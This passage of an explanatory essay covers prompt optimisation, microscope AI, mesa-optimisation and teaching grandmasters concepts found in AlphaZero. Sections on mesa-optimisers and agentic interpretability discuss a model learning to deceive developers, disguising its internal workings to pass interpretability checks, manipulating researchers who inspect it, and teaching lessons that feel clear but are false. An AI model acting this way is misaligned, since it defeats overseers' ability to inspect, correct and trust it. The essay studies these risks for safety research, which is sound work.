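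Almost any prior would penalise such strings heavily. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a typical unreadable prompt had a log probability of about −11.7 per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with −2.5 for SALVE's text. A 20-token string would therefore have a penalty of about 185 points relative to readable text of the same length, but an advantage of 0.02 points per example would cancel that over 10,000 examples.

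Fluent text that is about the wrong thing is harder to catch. One of Zhou and Ou's tasks was to pick the larger of two animals. The initial prompt, to pick the more intelligent animal, scored 51%. The optimised prompt, to pick the more "significant" of two numbers, scored 66%. A prior for natural text would penalise neither prompt much, but a person who had seen the questions would know that they were not about numbers. As with the huskies, that person's prior would decide the outcome only while there were few examples.

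False statements can also raise accuracy by correcting a weakness in the model that reads them. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a model that answered "unknown" too often on puzzles about who is telling the truth. The optimised prompt in effect banned that answer, although it is sometimes correct. More accurate advice, such as to try several approaches before giving up, worked less well because the model only partly followed it.

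In other cases the text is unrelated to the task. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for prompts about tone, ritual or persona, and rejected any that contained words related to the task or to careful reasoning. On seven sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, the largest model they tested averaged 73.2% with these prompts and 68.0% with prompts that a standard optimiser had written for each task. The results were closer for three smaller models, one of which did slightly better with the standard optimiser's prompts. Similar prompts, on themes such as being first, were more effective than a direct order at making models choose the first option. A reader would be unlikely to guess this effect from the text.

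Optimised text may also do worse on requirements that the score leaves out. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026), a preregistered study, tested GEPA and two other optimisers. On one set of questions, exact answers improved by 21 to 34 percentage points, while valid citations, which the score ignored, fell by 11 to 42 points. Most of the damage occurred because the new prompts made the model reason at length before answering, and a limit of 200 tokens cut many responses off before they reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the loss in content was below one point. Han and Kim did find a side effect, but it was much narrower than they had expected.

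### Would a human reader help?

A plausibility prior would not catch the prompts that Batorski and colleagues found, because advice to answer a medical question in a ceremonial tone is irrelevant but not implausible. In imitative generalisation the fit term would catch them, because people use the text, and a ceremonial tone does not help a person diagnose an illness. Every experiment described here lacks this check, because a language model or other software uses the text, and models respond to wording in ways that people do not.

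Human readers would be practical for a small search. At five minutes each, GEPA's budget of 1,000 scored responses would take about 83 hours. Zhou and Ou's search involves more than 100,000 candidate changes for each task, so a network would have to replace most of the readers.

People also have weaknesses that a false statement could correct. Suppose engineers hesitate to predict that a levee will fail, even when the evidence suggests it will. A manual that exaggerates the danger would then fit the old records better than an accurate one, just as the ban on "unknown" did for the puzzles. The prior would count against the manual only if the engineers recognised the exaggeration. If they later used the manual for structures they were not hesitant about, they would predict too many failures.

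## What is microscope AI, and why might it be safer than an agent?

Microscope AI leaves learned knowledge in the weights of an ordinary predictive network, whereas prompt optimisation stores it as text. People read the weights with interpretability tools and use what they find in their own decisions.

### Looking at data through a network

The idea grew out of work by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. His *Visualizing Representations* (2015) maps a network's activations using t-SNE, a method that shows each input as a point on a page and tries to keep inputs with similar activations close together. Training tends to give similar activations to inputs that the task treats alike. For example, different handwritten digits overlap when compared pixel by pixel, but they separate much more clearly after a single hidden layer.

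One network had learned to predict which words appear in each article of English Wikipedia. On its map, a large fraction of the articles fell into a few groups, such as sport, music, films and species. The size of the sports group surprised Olah until he realised that athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons often have their own articles. Looking at the network had taught him something about Wikipedia. He compared the network to a telescope, which is interesting mainly for what it shows about the stars, and argued that understanding a model must involve understanding its data.

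Another map in the essay suggests a limit to this argument. In a network that translated English into French, sentences clustered mainly by their first word. Olah suggested that this word mattered most because the network was about to produce the first French word. The map revealed how the translator worked, but very little about English or French. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) objects more generally to using interpretability for scientific discovery, because it interprets the model rather than the world. Engineers who found the levee pattern in a network would still have to test it, for instance by taking soil samples from levees that had failed.

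### Agents, oracles and microscopes

Evan Hubinger presented the idea as a safety proposal in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post that Olah considered a pretty accurate account of his views. By then Olah led Clarity, an interpretability team at OpenAI. He said that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term "microscope AI".

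An agent takes actions in the world, while an oracle produces useful answers. Olah's example of an oracle is Google Translate, which takes a sentence and gives people a translation to use. A microscope version of it would be an interface to all the knowledge of language that Google Translate has implicitly learned. A linguist might use it to study how two languages express politeness, without translating anything.

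In the levee case, an agent would hire contractors and build the levee. An oracle would answer the question "Will this levee fail?" With microscope AI, engineers would examine a network trained on river records, find the part that links clay, age and wet springs to failure, and use that knowledge to judge the draft bill.

The same network could serve as an oracle or a microscope, depending on whether people rely on its answers or on what they learn by inspecting it. An oracle has to be trained to answer honestly, which is hard to ensure when supervisors can label only what they understand. A microscope could be a network trained on past records to predict river levels, and its score would not depend on whether engineers like what it represents. This removes one incentive to give human-like answers, although people could still misread the network.

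Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, set out the proposal in two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on the data people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that it is not performing any optimisation.
2. Use the tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and let that knowledge guide human decisions.

The 2019 post also allowed for insights to guide actions "in some automated way", which would be less safe because an automated system could act on a misreading before anyone noticed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "microscope AI" to mean extracting insights from models in various sciences, with less emphasis on replacing agents. Olah ranked microscopes last among four ways interpretability might help with safety, and doubted that they could compete with agents.

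### Why it might be safer

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes identifies two safety advantages of microscope AI. Nobody has to deploy anything resembling an agent, and people inspect and understand everything before they use it. If a concept generalises badly, or part of the network contains an optimiser with its own objective, people will not rely on it unknowingly. They could also remove or modify the faulty part.

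Despite the first advantage, the network could still cause harm, because people act on what they find in it. In the discussion of the 2019 post, one commenter warned that a sufficiently capable system might manipulate researchers who examined its learned parameters. Another, Steven Byrnes, argued that the important safety feature is that the system does not model the consequences of its own outputs. A robot has to model those consequences to vacuum a floor, but a system can predict rainfall without doing so.

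Byrnes thinks it is not enough to train any powerful system and then give it no controls. People could study a system that had learned by pursuing rewards, but Olah thought such systems could go wrong in many more ways than systems trained only to predict. The proposal therefore depends on whether training for prediction produces a model that only predicts.

### Can a model predict without optimising?

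Safety researchers call a trained model a mesa-optimiser if it searches among possibilities for one that scores well on some objective. The term distinguishes the model's search from the training process, which also optimises. They worry that the model's objective may differ from the one its developers intended. Most proposals aim to give the model the right objective, but microscope AI aims to avoid having a mesa-optimiser at all.

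Hubinger doubts that modelling and optimising can be cleanly separated. A good model of the world should be able to answer a question such as "What is the best action for this agent in this situation?", and doing so probably requires some kind of search. For example, a model that predicts which levee design a skilled firm will submit may have to compare designs by cost and strength, as the firm would. It would then contain a procedure for finding good designs, even though its training rewarded only accurate predictions.

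A "pure" world model would have to exclude such questions, answer them without optimisation, or make them safe in some other way. Excluding them is easier if the data contain no people. Hubinger discusses a related proposal, STEM AI, which trains a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, partly because modelling an agent may make a model more likely to become one. A network trained only on soil and rainfall data might count as a pure world model. But repair logs record what people decided to repair, so a network that predicts them well may also have to model the engineers' choices.

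Later research found a simple kind of optimisation inside predictors. Suppose each number in a sequence is the previous number multiplied by an unknown W, and the sequence begins 2, 6, 18. A predictor can choose the W that minimises the total squared error:

(6 − 2W)² + (18 − 6W)²

The minimum is at W = 3, so the next number should be 54. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposed that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn to do something similar when predicting the next item, by fitting a small temporary model to each new sequence without changing their trained weights. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that a very simple transformer learns to do this when the data meet certain conditions. Under more general conditions, it does not carry out ordinary gradient descent.

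This sort of optimisation seems harmless, since its objective is only to fit the numbers it is given. But a strict version of the rule that developers should halt training if they see any optimisation would reject useful predictors. A workable rule would have to distinguish a procedure that fits a curve from one that plans to change the world. Interpretability tools would then have to identify both whether the model is optimising and what it is optimising for.

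### Finding an optimiser before it hides

Even with a clear definition, developers might not find a dangerous optimiser in time. Hubinger worries that a model might begin to optimise and learn to deceive its developers before they notice. It might then disguise its internal workings, making it harder to detect. Developers would therefore need to check often, using tools that could recognise optimisation while it was still crude.

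Training the model to pass the check may produce a model that passes without meeting the condition, a risk Hubinger raises in discussing other proposals. Halting training instead avoids this direct pressure, but developers who discard each failed model and start again are still selecting for models that pass. For illustration, suppose that 90% of training runs produce a dangerous optimiser, and that the tool catches 95% of these and never rejects a safe model. Of every 1,000 runs, 100 would produce safe models and 45 would produce optimisers that the tool misses, so about 31% of the models that pass would be dangerous.

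*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports a small experiment testing whether goals are visible in weights. Up to 1,000 simple networks were each trained on one of two artificial tasks, and a separate classifier was trained to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. With enough networks for a reliable test, the classifier did no better than chance. The paper argues that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The result is weak evidence against the microscope proposal, because the networks were tiny and the classifier used only weights, whereas interpretability tools can also use activations and experiments on the network. But it does suggest that a tool may fail to distinguish two goals even when they lead to clearly different behaviour.

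### Perfect prediction may not be safe

Christiano argues that the best predictor may contain a reasoner with its own goals. Hubinger takes this to mean that microscope AI is probably not "outer aligned", meaning that even a model with the lowest possible loss might not be one people want. The danger would then come from the training objective itself, as well as from accidents in training.

A deceptive reasoner inside an oracle could give a harmful answer once the stakes were high enough. Microscope AI removes this risk because nobody acts on the network's predictions. But people would still be trying to learn from the network, and if the reasoner could anticipate their inspection, it might have reason to make some of its internal workings look informative and harmless.

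Hubinger gives two reasons why this may not happen in practice. First, the argument concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and practical approximations to it might be safe. A network with limited size and computing time may be unable to run a sophisticated reasoner, or may predict better by using that capacity in other ways. Second, if the tools in step 1 can detect and prevent all optimisation, they would exclude the reasoner too. This second reason depends more than the first on solving the detection problem. Hubinger considered it a very open question whether such deceptive optimisation would occur.

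### Do stronger models become easier to understand?

Microscope AI also works only if people can learn the concepts in a powerful model. Olah drew a curve of how he thought interpretability might change as models became stronger. The simplest models are easy to understand because someone can read their few numbers directly. Slightly stronger models are confusing, perhaps because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on muddled substitutes. Models then become easier to understand until about human level, as their concepts become clearer. Beyond that, the concepts remain clear but become increasingly alien to people.

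If the curve is right, a microscope works best when the model knows roughly what people know, and less well as the model gains the knowledge that people most want from it. Olah still hoped that people could learn some of a more advanced model's concepts with effort. He hoped this was true of AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program that he guessed had concepts human players lacked. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger suggested that the decline at the end of the curve might disappear if AI assistants helped people interpret the model.

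The evidence for the curve was informal. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, easier to understand than the older and less accurate AlexNet. In a later comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he wrote that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 and that people should not take it too seriously. He suggested that weaker networks might instead have memorised more of their training examples, or stored more unrelated concepts in the same neurons (known as superposition). The pattern might also be peculiar to vision. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, pointed out that single-layer language models are easier to understand than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to understand.

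In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger or more accurate models were easier to understand. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activated one unit of a network, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine models. When the examples were natural images, people were right about 80% of the time, and they did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models were not easier to understand.

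In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) exposed a flaw in that test by replacing the strongly activating examples with almost uninformative ones. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, because they could rule out the wrong image without understanding the unit. Correcting for this swapped the two models' places in the ranking.

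Colin and colleagues devised a test in which 377 people either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. Four models trained for general use were harder to understand than an ordinary classifier of similar size. The classifier scored 86 on the clicking task, where 50 is chance, while the others scored between 71 and 80. This may be because the general models use "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. Yet interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any of three visual tasks, though with only six models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Features that responded to a small area of an image were easier to understand, and DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, scored higher than its predecessor, DINOv2.

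The study also casts doubt on the second safety advantage, that people understand what they use, because people can be confident that they have understood a feature when they have not. People were more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features than in those of the other five models' features, but DINOv2 came last on the clicking task, and different people's descriptions of its features agreed the least.

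In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found a rise and fall like the one in Olah's curve, but in how well networks predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' brains. The predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and then got worse. More accurate networks also relied less on the parts of an image that people consider important, and sometimes used background texture or watermarks instead. An unfamiliar feature may therefore be a shortcut in the data, from which people would learn nothing about the objects themselves.

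A model's design can also change the trend. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) added a module for human concepts to two families of language model. All four of its interpretability measures improved as training compute increased over a thousandfold range. These models were built to be interpretable and had at most 8 billion weights, so the results do not show what happens in ordinary models with superhuman knowledge. Together, these studies do not support a single curve for all networks, and they leave the most important claim about the curve, what happens beyond human level, largely untested.

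### Search first or interpret afterwards?

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* presents the two proposals as different ways to get a human-usable account of what a network knows. Microscope AI extracts the account from a trained network, while imitative generalisation searches for it directly. The two are more similar if z is an annotated network, because the search itself then produces a network that people can read.

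Microscope AI and imitative generalisation both depend on there being a human-readable account of what the model knows. Barnes suggests giving people aids such as amplification and debate, but these can't help if no such account exists. In that case, microscope AI may leave engineers with an accurate predictor that they can only partly explain, and imitative generalisation may give them a readable manual that predicts less accurately than an ordinary network.

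The timing also affects which concepts the model learns. In the husky example, an ordinary network may learn to detect snow, and people using a microscope would have to find the detector and recognise the mistake. Even if they removed it, the network might not have learned the features that identify a husky on grass. Imitative generalisation could use people's prior to favour those features during the search. *From Observation to Insight* similarly criticises interpreting models after training, because nothing in training requires a model to represent knowledge in a useful form. Microscope AI is more practical in one respect, because developers already know how to train good predictors but nobody has a comparable method of searching for z.

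Barnes offers the OpenAI Microscope as a small example of a usable account of what a network knows. It is a collection of images, produced by Olah's team, that shows what activates every significant neuron and layer in several vision networks. The team learned a lot about identifying dog breeds by exploring the images, although Barnes thought it was hard to tell whether people could learn everything a network knows from such tools. Dog experts already knew what the team learned about breeds, since the networks had been trained on labels written by people.

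## Can experts learn what a superhuman chess program knows?

Unlike the vision networks in the OpenAI Microscope, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned without any human examples. It started with the rules, played against itself, and became stronger than any human player. It may therefore use ideas that no person has had. A player who learns one of these ideas should be able to solve problems they could not solve before, and researchers can count how many.

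Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach four of the world's best players in this way. They wanted examples of knowledge that a machine has and people lack, which they write as M − H (machine knowledge minus human knowledge). Their example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. People noticed that move because they saw it played, whereas Schut and colleagues searched for such ideas inside AlphaZero's network, without deciding beforehand what they might be.

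### Finding a concept in the activations

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses these suggestions to explore moves and replies several steps ahead, then selects one line of play. It also leaves a record of the lines it explored and rejected. If AlphaZero selects a line because of some idea, that idea should show up more strongly in the network's activations along that line than along the rejected ones.

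Schut and colleagues represent the idea as a concept vector, v, with one entry for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a rejected one. The method finds

the v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

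Here ‖v‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the entries with minus signs ignored. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, so that v depends on only a few activations. (A working version has to require some minimum gap between the scores, because a v made entirely of zeros would meet the condition as written.)

For example, suppose a layer had only three activations. After one move they are 4, 1, 7 on the chosen line and 5, 1, 3 on the rejected one. After two moves they are 2, 6, 8 on the chosen line and 3, 2, 5 on the rejected one. The vector (0, 0, 1) scores the chosen line higher both times, by 7 to 3 and by 8 to 5. The vector (0, 1, 0) scores it higher only after the second move, because the lines tie at 1 after the first.

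One layer in the study has 16,384 activations, so a vast number of vectors would fit a single pair of lines. To narrow the choice, the method also compares the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off from it later. AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, in which case the inequality is reversed. If AlphaZero rates two lines about equally, its choice between them may be arbitrary, so Schut and colleagues leave such pairs out.

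The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's own games and kept those where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale of chess strength, which predicts a score of about 61% against the weaker one. The difference between their choices probably reflects something AlphaZero learned late in training.

The method assumes that each concept lies along one direction in the network's activations, so it can miss concepts stored in other ways. It also looks for a single concept behind each plan, though a plan may depend on several.

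### Is the concept teachable, and is it new?

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn each concept. For each vector they found prototypes, other positions where AlphaZero's chosen line scores higher on that vector. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the test positions. It trained on some of the prototypes, learning to match the finished program's preferences among moves, and was then tested on prototypes it had not seen. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

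A student might improve simply by copying a stronger player, so for comparison other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have required between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. However, the students that trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes may be good lessons in chess generally as well as in one particular concept.

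A network is also an imperfect substitute for a human pupil. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, trained one network to choose examples and another to learn from them. If the two train together, they can develop a private code in which, say, a picture of a giraffe stands for "dog". When the student was trained first, on random examples, and the teacher afterwards, the teacher chose examples that make sense to people. To teach "red", it picked a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, which had only their colour in common. People who saw pairs like this classified new images correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw random examples.

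On a harder task the scores were 18% and 8%. The lengths of some lines clustered around two values, but many people seem to have assumed that they clustered around one, and well-chosen examples did not correct that assumption. AlphaZero's student did not train jointly with its teacher, so the two probably did not develop a private code. But they share a design, and may share assumptions that a grandmaster does not have.

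The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted from each set a list of basic directions that together account for its activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions on each list:

novelty score = error using the human games − error using AlphaZero's games

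A concept passed the second filter only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better at every value of k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A comparison of the two whole sets of games supported the same conclusion. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, although AlphaZero's raw board positions were no more varied than the human ones. Neither comparison proves that an idea is unknown to people. A grandmaster may understand a plan that rarely occurs in grandmasters' games, and AlphaZero's own network produced the representation of those games.

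### Four grandmasters

All four players held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

1. The player solved a set of puzzles and wrote down their thinking.
2. The player studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Each player was given between 36 and 48 puzzles over the three phases, counting the first set twice. The players never saw a name or description for any concept. Puzzles were assigned at random to the first and last sets, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

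| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle asks for White's ninth move. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that develops a bishop to the square e3 and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster wanted it, so White seems to have gained nothing.

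The point becomes clear on move 13, when White takes a knight and lets Black capture the queen, then captures a bishop in return. A queen is usually counted as nine points and a knight and bishop together as six, but White stands better because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable. If Black had never pushed that pawn, the same sacrifice would lose. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness, and they sometimes sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain, but after AlphaZero's sacrifice White gains nothing immediately and continues developing pieces.

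In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this too, and after seeing the solution called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". On the new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four.

Schut and colleagues admit that it is not clear what the two positions have in common. In their summary, White exploits the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often while improving the placement of the pieces. They also compared the vector with vectors for human-labelled concepts, and found links to "space" and "recapture". If the grandmaster did learn the concept, they learned it from examples, since nobody has yet put it into words precisely.

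On five of the 13 concepts, the players did no better after the lessons. Schut and colleagues warn in their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), that a program's hidden knowledge may be hard to understand or learn from. They suggest that some concepts may be harder to teach than others, and that some puzzles may have been harder. They also mention overthinking, which is a real danger for someone who has just studied a series of strange moves. With only four puzzles per concept, a single missed move can turn a gain into no change.

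### How strong is the evidence?

The study describes no control group for the grandmasters. Some of the AI students trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the concepts helped or whether looking closely at any of AlphaZero's moves would have had the same effect. Players may also have just learned that these puzzles call for odd moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely look for hidden ideas. That is a reasonable guess, but an improvement from zero to five out of 12 is also what we would expect if a player had mainly learned to stop playing the natural move.

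The numbers are also small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But their tallies of eight gains, three ties and two losses, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. In a simpler test that ignores ties and the size of each change, chance would produce eight or more gains out of ten about 5% of the time. Even this test treats the 13 concepts as independent, although they come from only four people. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and ask for a larger study.

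The players needed different puzzles before and after because they had seen the answers to the first set. The puzzles were split at random, but with four per concept, one set could easily have been harder by chance.

When answers are marked by whether they match AlphaZero's move, a player gets no credit for finding a different move of equal strength and full credit for learning to copy one of AlphaZero's mistakes. Schut and colleagues also point out that AlphaZero trained to play the best move against any opponent, whereas people may choose moves that exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time.

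### Teaching with a control group

Nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster study. The closest experiment with a control group uses an invented game. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 people to make ten moves through a network of points, gaining or losing points on each move. A player who always takes the best immediate reward can earn up to 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. A player who first accepts three losses of 50 can reach moves worth 400 and earn up to 2,650. People dislike losses, so they rarely try this route. A small learning program found the strategy within five minutes.

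Brinkmann and colleagues arranged the players in 30 chains of five generations, with eight players in each generation. Half the chains began with eight people, and the other half with five people and three copies of the program. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves. Players then had to solve new networks by themselves. No player knew whether a demonstrator was a machine.

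In the human-only chains, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy. In all 15 chains with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it, and in nine of them people still knew it in the last generation, long after the last machines. In each later generation of the chains with machines, between about 30% and 50% of people described the strategy in writing, compared with almost nobody in the human-only chains. So people can learn a machine's discovery well enough to use it on new problems, and many can describe it.

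This was an easy case, however. The strategy can be stated in one sentence: take losses early to reach larger rewards later. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people discovered simpler strategies without help and could not pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Learners could also see who had scored best, and 87% of them chose to learn from that player. Engineers choosing between two theories of levee failure can't compare results this way until there is a flood. In the researchers' computer simulation, strategies did not spread when rewards were too noisy for learners to tell which player to copy.

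Go offers a much longer record of experts learning from machines, though without any control. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another, so that one move can affect several fights at once. It was fairly stable until 2007, then rose and peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's victory. It has since stayed high, close to the level of a strong Go program. General improvement is unlikely to explain the rise, because among amateurs the better players produce less tension.

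The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee, so AlphaGo cannot have started it. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with early search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those were much weaker than professionals, and a change in fashion among players would also fit the dates. If professionals learned this style from machines, they did so by studying moves and evaluations, without concept vectors, which makes the comparison missing from the chess study more important. Cerioli and colleagues also found that people's error rates rise as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals seem to have taken up more complicated positions without becoming as good as the programs at handling them.

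### Could these players judge AlphaZero?

The grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's moves, not judge them as a supervisor would. The two skills can come apart in either direction.

The puzzle scores may understate how well the players could judge AlphaZero's plans. After seeing one plan, a player explained that the queen move stops a black knight from reaching a good square and protects a pawn. Others called the ideas "clever" or hard to spot. For many decisions, a supervisor would only need to recognise a good plan in this way. But if the players had vetoed every move they would not have chosen, they would have blocked AlphaZero on more than half of the final puzzles. The share would presumably be lower in an ordinary game, because those puzzles were unusually hard.

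But the players knew that the lines they were studying came from a program far stronger than themselves, and an expert can usually find something to admire in a move they already believe is right. A better test of judgement, which the published study did not include, would mix AlphaZero's real plans with flawed plans that look just as deep, and ask the players to tell them apart before and after the lesson.

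The same gap would matter more for the levee. Suppose engineers study 40 sites where a network predicts failure, and learn to pick out such sites themselves. They would score well on 40 new sites from the same records even if the network had actually learned to recognise districts that keep poor repair logs, because they would have learned to recognise those districts too. People can check a disputed chess position by playing on from it or using another program, but to check the levee prediction they would have to understand the reason behind it, which the grandmasters' lesson did not cover.

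This also limits the study's relevance to imitative generalisation, because people cannot judge the plausibility of a manual that consists of a few dozen examples and no claims. The third phase does resemble the other half of the method, though, because it measures how well people answer new questions using what they were given.

### Human concepts in the deeper layers

The difficulty may be partly that the program's concepts have no names. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for six familiar concepts in another chess program, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. The concepts included control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to drive away. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each layer's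 activations to detect whether a position contained a given concept. For one kind of probe, they adapted the concept vectors of Schut and colleagues.

In the early layers, the best probes were right up to about 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, and guessing would give roughly 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from those that match human thinking.

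The measurements are more secure than that conclusion. A late layer has to produce a move, and it may discard or rearrange information that is no longer useful without replacing it with any superhuman idea. The probes could also miss a concept that a late layer stores in a more complicated form. And because the study compares layers within one finished program, it cannot show that programs become more alien as they get stronger, as Olah's curve predicts. An earlier study of AlphaZero itself, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), was more encouraging. It found that many human concepts could be predicted accurately from the trained network's activations, even though AlphaZero was trained without any human games.

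Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Concept-vector probes trained on ordinary chess scored 4 to 11 percentage points lower on these positions. The researchers take this as a sign that the program has memorised patterns and does not understand the concepts, but some of the drop may come from the probes, since they had also learned from ordinary chess.

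If a program's best ideas match no existing concept (the ontology mismatch described earlier), one remedy is to name them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words for concepts that would otherwise take a paragraph or a book to explain. Researchers can add such a word to a language model, train the model to use it for some property, and then ask the model what it means. The answer can be accurate without helping people understand the word. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a model that learned a new word for one-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym, which no person would have understood, but requests for "a lack answer" did produce much shorter replies.

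### A model that teaches by conversation

The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's preferred line but could not query the program, so if their own move was worse, they had to work out why themselves. Schut and colleagues suggest that future players might try their moves against the program and see how it replies.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt et al., 2025) goes further and proposes that the model should do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, a language model holds a long conversation with a person, works out what that person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help them understand the model better. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, which examine the network's internals without its cooperation.

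In their hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It would name a new concept, design puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, and answer the player's questions. The player would then predict whether the concept applies to each of several new positions, and researchers would compare the predictions with the model's classifications. If they can't obtain those classifications, they could check whether the player's rating improves instead.

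Testing people on new cases is a sound way to check whether they have learned something or only feel that they have. But two players will ask different questions, and a model can respond quite differently to small changes in wording, so researchers cannot easily compare conversations or tell which part of a lesson worked. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people for cheap early tests, although the experiments by Milli and colleagues show how a human pupil's assumptions can differ from a network's. Models also often cannot correctly explain their own behaviour, much as native speakers often cannot explain the grammar they use.

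The method depends on the model teaching honestly. Kim and colleagues accept that it may be the wrong tool if a model is deliberately and successfully deceptive, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work. To teach well, a model needs an accurate picture of what its pupils believe and will fail to notice, which would also help it deceive them. Training a model to satisfy its pupils could also reward lessons that feel clear but are false.

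As a partial safeguard, Kim and colleagues imagine researchers questioning a model while switching off or amplifying parts of its network, as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence the researchers could see. Kim and colleagues present no experiment on this, and the method would work only if the researchers could interpret what they saw inside the network.

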